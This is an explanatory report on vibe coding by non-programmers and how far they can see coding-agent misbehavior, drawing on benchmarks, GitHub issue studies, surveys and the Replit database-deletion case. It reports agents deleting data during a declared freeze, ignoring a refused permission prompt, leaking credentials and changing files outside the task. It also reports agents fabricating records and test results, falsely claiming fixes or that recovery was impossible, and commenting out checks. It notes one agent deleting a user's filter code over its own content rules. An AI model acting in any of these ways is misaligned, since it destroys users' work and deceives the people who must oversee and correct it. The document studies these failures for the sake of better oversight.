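# Vibe coding by non-programmers and the visibility of agent misbehavior

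## What vibe coding is and who does it

Vibe coding is making software by prompting an AI and judging the result mainly by running it, with little or no reading of the code. The AI is usually a coding agent, which writes code and also takes actions such as running commands, changing files or altering databases. Many people who now work this way are non-programmers, who lack the training to read or check the agent's code.

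The owner of a small hair salon might make a booking site by describing it to an agent. The owner asks for a larger calendar on the front page and tells the agent to leave the client records alone. The agent changes the records anyway, then reports only that the calendar is ready. A programmer could find the change in the list of commands the agent ran. The owner can open the same list but cannot understand it, and so has to rely on the site on the screen and the agent's report. There are only partial answers so far to how often people in this position notice that something went wrong, whom they hold responsible, and whether anyone else ever hears of it.

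### Where the term came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied the post to a blog on 6 February, and Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) reprints it in full. Karpathy described talking to the AI by voice, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back into the chat without comment. When a bug would not go away, Karpathy worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. The code grew beyond what Karpathy could follow without a long time spent reading it. Karpathy thought this was not too bad for "throwaway weekend projects".

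Karpathy is an experienced programmer, so he adopted each of these habits by choice. The term soon stopped implying that skill. By late March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) was explaining vibe coding as a way for people who do not know how to code to create apps and websites.

Researchers have mostly used the term "vibe coding" for both programmers and non-programmers. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources by or about people who work this way. They define vibe coding by minimal review of the code, and apply the term to professionals making quick prototypes as well as to people with no coding knowledge. They single out people who can build a product but cannot debug it as a newly vulnerable group.

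Fowler's definition, from May 2026, is stricter: the vibe coder does not look at the code at all. Many professionals now let an AI write all of their code but still review it and care about its structure. Fowler wants to call this agentic programming, but concedes that many people already use "vibe coding" for both. This double usage makes statistics about vibe coding harder to interpret. Fawzy and colleagues, for instance, cite a report that a quarter of the startups in one 2025 intake of the investor Y Combinator had code written almost entirely by AI, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

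### What happens in a session

Replit, a company whose app builder runs in a web browser, tells new users that they need no code or technical knowledge. Its instructions describe fairly accurately how a session goes on this kind of hosted service.

The user begins with a prompt that describes in everyday language what the app should do. The agent may respond with a plan. According to Replit's *Build with Agent*, the plan sets out what the agent intends to build, how to tell when the work is done, what is out of scope, and the steps in order. The agent does not always wait for approval before it starts work, so Replit advises users who want to approve the plan first to say so.

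Then the agent writes code, the instructions that a computer carries out, and saves it in files. It also runs commands, which are typed instructions that take effect at once, for example to install a component or delete a folder. If the app has to keep records of things such as clients, bookings or payments, the agent sets up a database to store and organize them. Replit lists all of this as the agent's work, along with later changes to the database's structure.

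This work produces logs and diffs. A log is a running record of what a program did and which errors it encountered. A diff compares a file line by line before and after a change, and programmers usually use diffs to review each other's work. Both are accurate and detailed, but nearly useless to someone who can't read code.

Before some actions, the agent or platform shows the user a permission prompt asking whether to go ahead. Replit asks for confirmation before it starts paid work and before it restores an earlier version of a project. Anyone can answer a question about cost, but deciding whether to run a particular database command is much harder for someone who does not know what the command does.

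The next step is testing, which means checking that the software does a particular thing, such as refusing a booking for a past date. Replit's agent tests its own work regularly, and the company also urges users to preview the app and try it as a customer would. Its checklist includes whether the requested change happened, whether the app still works on a phone, and whether the agent changed something unrelated. A non-programmer can check only part of that last item, because such a change may not show on any screen.

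The agent may also summarize what it changed, and Replit tells users to read this summary as well as the plan. The agent writes both, and for a non-programmer they are likely to be the most informative documents in the session.

A user can undo the agent's work, but only after noticing that something is wrong. Replit saves checkpoints as the agent works, and a button on each one restores the project to that state, with a separate checkbox for the database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the database used for building rolls back together with the code, and the Core, Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans include scheduled backups, which are copies of data kept in case the original is lost.

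The last step is deployment, or publishing, which makes the app available to other people. From then on, the app has two versions. The development version is still being built, and its database holds test entries. Customers use the production version, which holds their real data. On Replit, the agent can change the development database but can only read the production one. Replit introduced this separation after its agent deleted a user's live database, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

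*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's role more formally. It models vibe coding as a system of a human, a project and an agent, and gives the human two functions. The first turns knowledge of a problem into instructions. The second maps the set of outputs O to {0, 1} × F, meaning that the human looks at what the agent produced, accepts or rejects it, and gives feedback F. Ge and colleagues have developers in mind, but the model also fits the salon owner, who accepts or rejects outputs on much less evidence. O can include code, diffs and logs for a programmer, but for a non-programmer it is, in practice, the running app and the agent's prose.

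### People who cannot read code and people who do not

A programmer who accepts every change unread has no more information at that point than the salon owner. If they become suspicious, the programmer can open the diff or the log, although this may take hours in a large project. The non-programmer can try the app again, restore an earlier version, find someone who reads code, or ask the agent. Replit often advises users to ask the agent. It tells them to describe any fault they find in the chat, and if they can't decide whether to repair a change or undo it, they can ask for help comparing the two options.

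Some people fall between programmers and non-programmers, such as a designer who can follow the code for a page layout but not for a payment system. Platforms publish figures on accounts, job roles and projects, but each is an imperfect measure of the number of non-programmers because none records whether a person can follow the code.

Ashley Bowden (2026) reported in March, in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*, that Replit has 50 million users. Bowden's description of these users includes engineers and students as well as teachers, so the number of non-programmers is probably far below 50 million.

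*A first look at the build economy* (2026), from Lovable, another app builder, provides more direct evidence, drawing on usage data up to May 2026 and a user survey. It reports that 80% of the people building describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. Lovable has a commercial interest in these findings, and people in non-technical roles may still know how to program. For example, founders are among the fastest-growing groups on the platform, and some are former engineers. Still, non-programmers would be a minority only if a great many of the people in non-technical roles were programmers.

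The company's other figures count projects. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), from August, put the total at more than 60 million since the launch in November 2024. In November, Elena Verna, who is responsible for growth at the company, gave a rate of 1.2 million new projects a week in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). That rate would add about 62 million projects in a year, roughly as many as the first 21 months produced. The number of people is far smaller, because one person may start dozens of projects and abandon nearly all of them. If the average were as high as twenty projects each, 60 million projects would come from three million people, and 80% of those would be 2.4 million. The average of twenty is an assumption, but the result suggests that the non-programmers on this one platform number in the millions.

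They have also moved away from weekend projects. Fowler recommends vibe coding for disposable software that only its author or a few close collaborators use. Eight in ten of Lovable's users intend to make money from what they have built, and the company lists customer databases, inventory systems and online shops among their projects. Apps made on the platform received 720 million visits a month according to the June report, and more than a billion according to Verna in November. Visitors may enter an address or a card number without knowing how the maker checked the app.

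General-purpose personal agents, which act through a user's email, files and accounts, expand the group further to include people who may never have meant to make software.

### Kinds of misbehavior and kinds of failure

Agent misbehavior is anything an agent does or reports that departs from what the user asked for or allowed, whatever the cause. If a user asks for a different shade of blue on one button and the agent redesigns the login page, the agent has misbehaved in this sense, even if the new page is better.

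Two forms of agent misbehavior matter most for people who cannot read code. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something the user wanted to keep, as when an agent erases a folder of photographs to free up space. In a misrepresentation, the agent gives a false account of what it did or found, for example by reporting that it fixed a bug that is still there.

Either form of misbehavior can be visible or silent. A visible failure has effects that the user can see without reading code, commands or logs, such as a site that will not load or a button that does nothing. In a silent failure, the software still appears to work, and the problem can be found only by reading code, commands or logs, or through an outside check. For example, an app may run well while storing its customers' passwords where any stranger can fetch them.

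| | Visible failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | The agent empties the client list, and the list on the screen is blank. | The agent switches off the nightly backup, and the app runs as before. |
| Misrepresentation | The agent reports that it added a payment button, and the page has no such button. | The agent reports that every test passed, and it ran none. |

These definitions leave open whether the misbehavior is intentional. A false report may come from a guess, a command that failed without an error message, or something closer to deceit, and the user sees the same false statement in each case. Fowler attributes much of the trouble to language models' tendency to present incorrect facts with great confidence.

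A 2026 case shows several of these failures in one small app. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, used Google's app builder to make a program for managing school trips. Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements to her description of the app. After about seven minutes, the agent reported that it had built the app according to all the specified requirements and rules.

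The two of them spent more than 24 working hours on testing, and the agent's report turned out to be wrong. The description specified a program in Microsoft Access, a desktop database product, but the agent delivered a website made to look like one. In some tables of totals, the headings were one column to the left of their figures. Anyone who opened the app could see these faults, but another was harder to find. The description limited the app to students born after 2013, and the agent's report listed this among the rules the app enforced. The pop-up calendar blocked earlier dates, but a user could type in any date, including one in the future.

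Christian Mancas examined the database design, and the teacher tested how the app behaved. A non-programmer could therefore have found the birth-date fault, but only by thinking to type a date that the calendar would not allow. This was one app, made by a teacher who already knew database programs well and had an expert at hand, so it can't show how often such reports are false. It does show that a "visible" failure is one that a user could see, though the user may still miss it. A failure can also become visible over time. If an agent switches off a backup, for example, a user may not notice until they need it.

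## What a user who cannot read code can still see

Agent misbehavior can leave signs in the running app, the user's own files and data, and the bill, all of which anyone can check. It can also leave signs in the agent's summary and permission prompts, which use mostly everyday language, and in diffs, the command history, test results and logs, which take some training to read.

### Nine places where misbehavior can show

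Non-programmers focus mostly on the running app. They can see that a page will not load or that a list has gone blank, but only on the screens they open and with the entries they try.

Non-programmers have an advantage in checking their own files and data. A hair salon owner who knows the clients by name would probably spot an invented client or a missing regular sooner than a hired engineer. The advantage shrinks as the data grows, since nobody can remember thousands of records.

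A user who cannot read code can still understand a bill, though it may arrive long after the agent's mistake. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services, without giving any warning. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A programmer could have found the problem on the first day by reading the settings, but this one learned of it from the bill, as a non-programmer would have.

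A non-programmer can read the agent's summary but cannot tell from it alone whether it is true. Another developer in the same study told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed that it had undone the change and that the diff was clean. The developer could open the diff and see that the change was still there. A non-programmer would also have noticed that the system was down, but would have had only the agent's word that the file had been restored.

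Permission prompts can warn a user before any harm happens, but only about actions that the agent or platform asks about. The agent may also ignore the user's answer. One developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames on a site, and the agent treated the filter's list of banned words as a breach of its own content rules. It asked to change the file, the developer selected "no", and it deleted the code anyway.

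The command history can show actions that a diff misses. A project's database is usually not among the files that a diff compares, so a command that empties it may leave the diff blank and appear only in the command history. The history can also show actions that don't change the app at all. In one report, an agent trying to fix an authorization error searched the developer's computer for passwords and keys, then put them into a web request that exposed them in an outside service's logs.

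A user who cannot read code can understand a message that 40 tests passed, but it takes some knowledge of code to tell whether those tests check anything important. An agent can rewrite a test so that it passes no matter what the app does, and the user will still see the same message.

Logs are usually reliable when the user opens the original, but agents also quote logs and other records in the chat, and those quotations may be false. After one agent's changes crashed a program, the agent invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. A programmer can compare such a quotation with the real record, but a non-programmer may never learn that a separate record exists.

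### Six kinds of misbehavior, traced through those places

The table below groups the nine places by how much skill they demand.

| Misbehavior | App, own data and bill | Summary and permission prompts | Diffs, commands, tests and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | A blank list or a missing file, once the user opens it | A prompt may show the command, and the summary may omit it | The command history shows the deletion |
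| Inventing data | Names or figures that the user does not recognize | The summary may present the data as real | The code or commands that made up the records |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | A missing feature, if it has a place on the screen | The false claim itself | No change in the diff to match the claim |
| Weakening or skipping tests | Nothing, until the untested fault occurs | A statement that all tests passed | A diff of the altered tests, or a log of which tests ran |
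| Changing things outside the task | An unexpected change on a familiar screen, a higher bill, or nothing | Often no mention | A list of every changed file |
| Removing a security check | Usually nothing | Possibly a description of the removal as a fix | The deleted lines in the diff |

A non-programmer has some chance of catching deleted data, invented data and missing features, because all three can be visible on screen. How soon they notice depends on their habits. A salon owner would notice an empty booking calendar the same morning, but might not notice that last year's accounts are missing until taxes are due.

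Weakened tests and missing security checks seldom show up where a non-programmer looks. These problems can even make the app seem better. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that had to fix a mismatch between two kinds of data. It disabled the code that checked the data by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores, and left notes to repair it later. The error message went away, as the user had asked, and the user could see no other change.

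A non-programmer could still catch some missing security checks by trying to break in. The salon owner could log out and paste in the address of a client's page, or log in as one client and try to open another's record. The owner wouldn't need to read code to do this, but would need to think of what an intruder might try.

### How often agents overstep while completing a task

We cannot tell from individual stories how common any of this is. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that checks what an agent did along the way as well as whether it finished. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks based on 1,823 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from 115 real software projects. The tasks are of three types: writing missing code, moving or deleting files, and running or testing existing code.

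Each task limits what the agent should do. For example, an agent asked to run a function should report the result and leave the project unchanged. Eleven measures record departures from the expected behavior. Seven automatically compare the project before and after the task, for example to check whether a file has disappeared. For the other four, an AI model reads the log of the agent's actions and judges whether the agent read the right files, changed the computer's setup unnecessarily, wasted computing resources or failed the task.

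Do and colleagues tested each of ten combinations of an agent and an AI model on a sample of 1,000 of the 7,400 tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed almost all of its tasks, and its results show most clearly how much an agent can misbehave while still completing its work.

| Claude Code's tasks | Failed the task | Left unrequested files | Changed unrelated files | Deleted files without being asked | Changed the setup unnecessarily |
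|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (600) | 1.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Managing files (200) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Running or testing code (200) | 0.5% | 79.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 28.0% |

On the 200 tasks that involved running or testing code, the agent failed one and left unrequested files behind in 158. It therefore succeeded but overstepped in at least 157 tasks (78.5%), even if the failed task was one of the 158. A user who checked only whether the job was done would have been satisfied nearly every time.

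Most of these extra files were probably harmless. The benchmark lets an agent create a temporary test file if it deletes the file afterwards, so an agent that fails to delete it counts as overstepping. One of the benchmark's most prominent findings is that, for one combination, agents altered user-supplied material in about half of the code-writing tasks. On those tasks, the measure covers only the written description attached to each function, so it does not show that half the programs were damaged.

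The deletions are more serious. In one type of task, the agent had to remove the one file that did not belong in a folder. OpenHands, an open-source agent, deleted at least one other file in 33 of 50 attempts when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI judge counted only 11 of the 50 as failures, so it passed at least 22 attempts in which the agent had deleted something it should have kept. Either the agent removed the right file along with others, or the judge approved work that had failed. Either is a problem for a user who relies on a report that the task is complete.

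An agent's closing report can answer the user's question and still leave out damage the agent caused. Do and colleagues describe an agent that only had to run one function in a text-summarizing program. It overwrote one of the program's files with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file while cleaning up, and reported that the function had "successfully executed". Another agent had to test a function, changed two unrelated files to make the test run, and reported that it had "tested successfully". A programmer might find the missing file in the diff, but only by deciding to look after reading a report of success.

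The most frequent fault in the benchmark was that agents acted without reading all the files their task depended on, or read files they did not need. No user would see this fault on a screen, yet its rate reached 98.5% in one combination's attempts at running and testing code.

These numbers are uneven in quality. The automatic file comparisons are fairly solid, but the AI judge is less so. Do and colleagues had three people label 200 attempts, and the judge matched the majority on 72% of the labels for whether the task had failed. For unnecessary changes to the setup it matched 92.5%, which sounds better but means less. The usual correction for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

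κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The judge scored −0.01 on setup changes. Since Pₒ was 0.925, Pₑ must have been about 0.926, so chance would have produced about the same agreement. Do and colleagues attribute the low score to how rare setup changes were in much of the sample, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree by chance. That may be right, but it means that the sample is weak evidence of whether the judge can recognize a setup change. The 28% in the table and the benchmark's highest figure for setup changes, 53%, therefore deserve less weight than the 79%.

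Do and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether adding written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, would reduce misbehavior in two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average rate of misbehavior rose from 12.8% to 13.0% for one agent and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% for the other. Combining the rules with narrower tools chosen for each task lowered the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%, respectively. Someone who cannot read code can write rules in a prompt, but would usually depend on the platform to provide the narrower tools.

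All the tested models date from 2025, and the tasks came from programmers' projects, so the exact percentages may not hold for someone who builds a booking site with a newer model. The gap between finishing a task and staying within its limits is more useful, because a non-programmer normally judges an agent by whether it finishes the task.

### What programmers notice and report

Al Hasan and Biswas collected failures that users had already noticed. They searched 68,816 academic papers from 22 conferences and journals and kept 185 that dealt with failures in AI-written code. They also gathered 16,586 public fault reports, called issues, from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. The issues came from 13 AI coding models and tools. The researchers used votes from three AI models to select 789 issues as describing a real safety failure, and human reviewers confirmed 547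 of them.

The reviewers sorted the failures into 33 types. The percentages below cover the types most relevant here, and they add up to more than 100 because one incident can belong to several types.

| Type of failure | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Irreversibly deleted data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
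| Authorization bypass | Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the project or of earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claimed an action or a check with no evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented unsafe or unchecked work with great confidence | 50 | 9.1% |
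| Insecure practice | Wrote working code that broke basic security rules | 41 | 7.5% |
| Inconsistency | Gave an explanation that contradicted its code | 34 | 6.2% |
| Evasive repair | Hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 | 2.4% |

Al Hasan and Biswas use words like "deception" to describe an agent's output and make no claim about its intent, so all of these false accounts count as misrepresentations here. The 185 academic papers had almost nothing on them, and none covered deception, fabrication or false assurance. Ten of the papers dealt with copyright, which came up in only one GitHub issue.

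Hidden test failures and contradictory explanations have the lowest counts in the table, but they may not be rare. An incident could enter the study only if someone noticed it, understood it well enough to describe it and reported it publicly. A person has to read both the explanation and the code to notice that they contradict each other. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers favor failures that are severe and easy to observe.

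Their analysis of causes also suggests that 13 is too low a count for this kind of behavior. They attribute 122 incidents (22.3%) at least partly to agents that pursued a stand-in for the real goal, such as getting rid of an error message. Many of these incidents were labeled differently because they ended in another kind of failure.

The consequences were mostly easier to see than the causes. The reviewers recorded a degraded or broken system in 411 of the 547 incidents, lost data in 170 and financial loss in 48. A non-programmer would probably have noticed many of these, since anyone can see that a site has crashed. Programmers could also find out what the agent had done, which may be why such detailed reports exist.

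The study shows that trained users with every record available still discovered some failures through a crash or a bill. It doesn't measure how often agents fail, because it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also doesn't show what non-programmers notice, since most people who file issues on GitHub are programmers.

### The Replit case, event by event

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent about 100 hours building a commercial app with Replit's agent. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of online software businesses. He posted about the project on X nearly every day, so this is one of the few cases where an outsider can follow what a user saw and when.

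Lemkin's technical background is not entirely clear. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* called him a venture capital investor. A post on his company's site, SaaStr, describes building more than ten apps "without writing a line of traditional code". Whether or not he can read code, he worked in this case as a non-programmer would.

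In the best-known version of the story, the agent deleted a database and then tried to cover up the deletion, as SFist (2025) put it, "by fabricating reports and user data". Lemkin's own posts give a different order of events.

TechTarget's chronology dates the fourth day of the project to 13 July and the eighth to 17 July. On the eighth day, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been lying all day and "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He also accused it of lying about a unit test, a small automatic check of one part of a program. The posts about the deletion came afterwards. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes the posts in the same order but dates them about a day later, possibly because of time zones. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* also places the fake data on the day before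 the deletion.

Gil writes in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by day four the agent had already made up reports and people, was overwriting real database entries with fake ones, and had built a fake algorithm to make the app seem to work.

| Event | When | What Lemkin saw | Would reading code have shown it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents people and reports | By 13 July, and again on 17 July | An app that seemed to work, with false records and reports in it | Probably |
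| The agent misreports a unit test | 17 July | The agent's statements about the test | Yes, by checking the test and its result |
| The agent deletes the live database during a freeze | 17 or 18 July | A message that the database appeared empty | Only by reading the commands, and not in time to stop it |
| The agent says recovery is impossible | Between the deletion and 19 July | The agent's statement, and then a successful rollback | No |
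| The agent breaks another freeze | 20 July | A new change seconds after he posted about the problem | No |

The invented records are the clearest example of a silent failure. The app looked complete because the agent had filled it with plausible material. A programmer who opened the code would probably have found the instructions that created the fake people, or seen that the algorithm did no real calculation. Someone who knew the contacts personally could have spotted strangers among them, but this is hard with a large list, and The Register reports that Lemkin later described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

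Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do "this", but accounts differ on what "this" referred to. The Register places the remark directly after mentioning the fictional people, while a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, connects it to changes to the code.

The agent's account of its own work hid other faults. heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes a performance report in which the agent falsely stated that almost all the app's systems were working. A programmer could have checked both that report and the claim about the unit test by running the tests and reading the output. Neither TechTarget nor The Register explains how Lemkin discovered that the claim about the test was false. Running more tests was also unsafe, because he later found that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test without deleting the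 database.

The deletion itself was much easier to notice. Lemkin had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything, and had left the project for a while. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an account in which he returned to find that the agent had erased the data. The first sign in his posts is a screenshot of the agent's output, with the comment that there would be "hell to pay" if it had deleted his database between sessions. heise quotes the output as saying that "the database appears empty". SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. The app was for looking up those contacts, so Lemkin would probably have seen the loss on the screen even if the agent had not reported it.

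Skill in reading code would have made little difference here. A programmer watching the command history might have known about the deletion a few hours earlier, but the command took effect at once. A programmer could also have used the history to explain the loss without the agent's help. Lemkin relied on the agent's claim that it had "panicked", and such confessions are weak evidence of what caused a failure.

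The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. It was wrong, and by 19 July he had recovered the data with a rollback. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own instructions, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Replit described this as a feature of the development environment, so someone with a live database might still have had doubts, but they could settle them by trying the rollback, which took a willingness to doubt the agent more than any knowledge of code.

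Lemkin also wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, so the idea of a cover-up did not come only from journalists. His posts clearly connect only one false statement with the deletion, the one about recovery. They connect the fake data with bugs that the agent had failed to fix before the deletion.

Lemkin learned of the database deletion soon after it happened, from a sentence in plain English. By then, invented records had been accumulating for days in an app that appeared to be making progress. If the agent had instead emptied the database first and then refilled it with invented people, a user watching the screen might have missed the loss completely.

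On 20 July the agent breached the freeze a second time, just after he had posted that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit. A diff would have shown exactly what the agent changed, but he could see without one that his instruction had failed.

SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* advises people to set aside a month for an app fit for real customers and to expect to spend 60% of that time testing. It also warns that agents will make up data and features and claim that everything works. A user who follows this advice will find more faults in the app, but will still have trouble finding any that have no visible effect on it.

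### A loss that anyone would notice

In November 2026 an agent deleted a law professor's lecture notes. The professor needed no technical skill to notice, because the notes were the professor's own work and anyone who teaches from notes would find them missing when preparing the next class, if not before. A programmer might have had an advantage only in tracing the command responsible or recovering the files.

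Lemkin's empty database was the same kind of loss. The fake people in his app were harder to detect because the app still showed him data, whereas the professor could see that something was missing. If the agent had removed only one old set of notes from a folder of several hundred, the professor might not have noticed for years, and a software engineer might not have either.

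## How often non-programmers check the work and catch errors

A sign of trouble helps users only if they look for it and recognize it. Researchers have surveyed vibe coders about how often they check the AI's work, and a few experiments measure how many problems people find. Nearly all of this research concerns errors in what an AI produced, such as a wrong calculation. An agent deleting a file nobody mentioned is a different kind of problem, so error detection is only a proxy for detecting misbehavior.

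### Who says they check

For *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026 through Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. They compared three groups of 54. The non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience, the novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the professionals had written or reviewed code as part of their work or research.

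The three groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the six statements about the quality of AI-generated code. All three tended to agree that the code is sometimes clean and well structured, and that it is often flawed.

The groups differed more in how often they checked the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, so by their own account more than half sometimes don't. About the same share of novices chose "often". The non-developers' answers were spread across the lower frequencies, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking.

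Answers about specific habits showed fewer differences between the groups. The table gives each group's median answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Habit | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Testing or reviewing it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusting it without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
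| Asking the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompting again after an error instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes giving up on debugging because the code makes no sense | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant, and both concern what people do after something has visibly gone wrong. Even there, group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and 7% in answers about giving up.

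Non-developers said they tested or reviewed code about as carefully as professionals said they did, but the two groups may have meant different things by the same answer. A professional may have read the code, while a non-developer may have clicked through the app.

Fawzy and colleagues then controlled for how long and how much people had vibe coded, and how many hours a week they coded without AI. The group labels no longer predicted checking, but each step up the scale of hours coded without AI raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. This suggests that practice matters more than what people call themselves. Skill may still matter, because hours spent coding without AI are a rough measure of it.

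The survey has other weaknesses as evidence about non-programmers who use agents. Three-quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT, while only 6% of the non-developers used Claude and 2% used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so many of the answers probably describe code from a chatbot. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI, so some of the others may be able to read code. Also, of the 96 people whose answers could be matched with ones they gave about four weeks earlier, 25 had classified themselves differently, though only one had moved between non-developer and professional.

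A 2025 review of 101 practitioner sources by Fawzy and colleagues includes 132 accounts of how people checked their code or failed to. In 48 of them (36%), people skipped checks, and in another 24 (18%) they simply trusted the code. People tested or edited the code by hand in 38 accounts (29%) and left the checking to the AI in 13 (10%).

These are percentages of text passages, and one article could supply several. The selection of sources also favored accounts of skipped checks, because the reviewers looked for signs of vibe coding such as minimal testing and excluded experienced developers who applied critical oversight throughout. Only one of the 132 accounts described giving up because the code was too confusing, although the survey's groups differed most on this habit. People who get stuck may be less inclined to publish an article about it.

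In both studies, people asked the AI to check its own work. One source in the review warned that this gives a false sense of security, because the model that introduced the errors also fixes them. According to the survey, professionals rely on these checks about as much as non-developers do, but are better able to judge the result.

### What non-programmers find when they look

People might miss errors because they trust the AI too much or have no reason to make an effort. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried to rule out both explanations. They recruited 10 people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least once a month, and had no professional programming or data science experience.

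Each participant judged eight analyses that an AI model had made of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. Participants read an explanation of each analysis's method and results but did not see the code. Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations where necessary to match the code. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They earned $8, and the three best performers also earned a $6 bonus.

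The participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed flaws that could lead to a bad business decision.

One of the simpler flaws was in a pricing analysis. The task was to estimate how far sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI needed to predict sales at prices across that range and pick the best result, but it tested only $1,000. If sales would have been highest at $850, for example, the analysis could not have shown it. A reader could spot the problem without knowing statistics by comparing the question with what the AI had done. Five of the 10 participants noticed the flaw.

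Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people and new AI responses. This time the explanations had clearly separated steps. In half of each person's tasks, every step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task without the alternatives caught the flaw, compared with four of the nine who saw it with them.

The groups are too small to show that clear formatting nearly solves the problem or that extra information undoes the benefit. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap at least as wide as eight to four would still occur about 13% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Formatting alone also made a substantial difference only for the pricing flaw. On four of the other tasks, people found the most flaws when they had the alternatives.

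Participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales did not account for holidays, which people in marketing should know about. An agent's summary that leaves out a deletion has the same kind of gap, and a reader would have to think of the deletion without any help from the text.

About 72% of the valid flaws that participants identified involved technical content, but some of their other objections were wrong. One participant, for example, thought that more of the data should go toward testing a model than toward building it.

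Virk and Liu had no comparison group of programmers, so their results can't show how much better programmers would have done. They also acknowledge that people might find more errors in their usual work, since survey participants had only a written account of an unfamiliar company.

### How closely professionals look

Anthropic's usage data gives some idea of how people oversee agents in real work. Claude Code's users include non-programmers, but software workers are the largest occupational group, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

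Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. One in four interactive sessions begins with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are probably safe. Still, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, but they are also easier to read and come up less often.

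An Anthropic study from February 2026 tracked how these habits change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to watching for moments to step in. The figures don't measure how often they interrupted because the agent had misbehaved, and experience here means time with Claude Code, not programming skill.

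Developers can also miss information that the agent gives them. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) describes a developer looking for a link to documentation. The agent's reply contained the link, but the reply was so long that the developer did not notice it and searched the web instead. Other participants lost track of the agent's actions while working alongside it.

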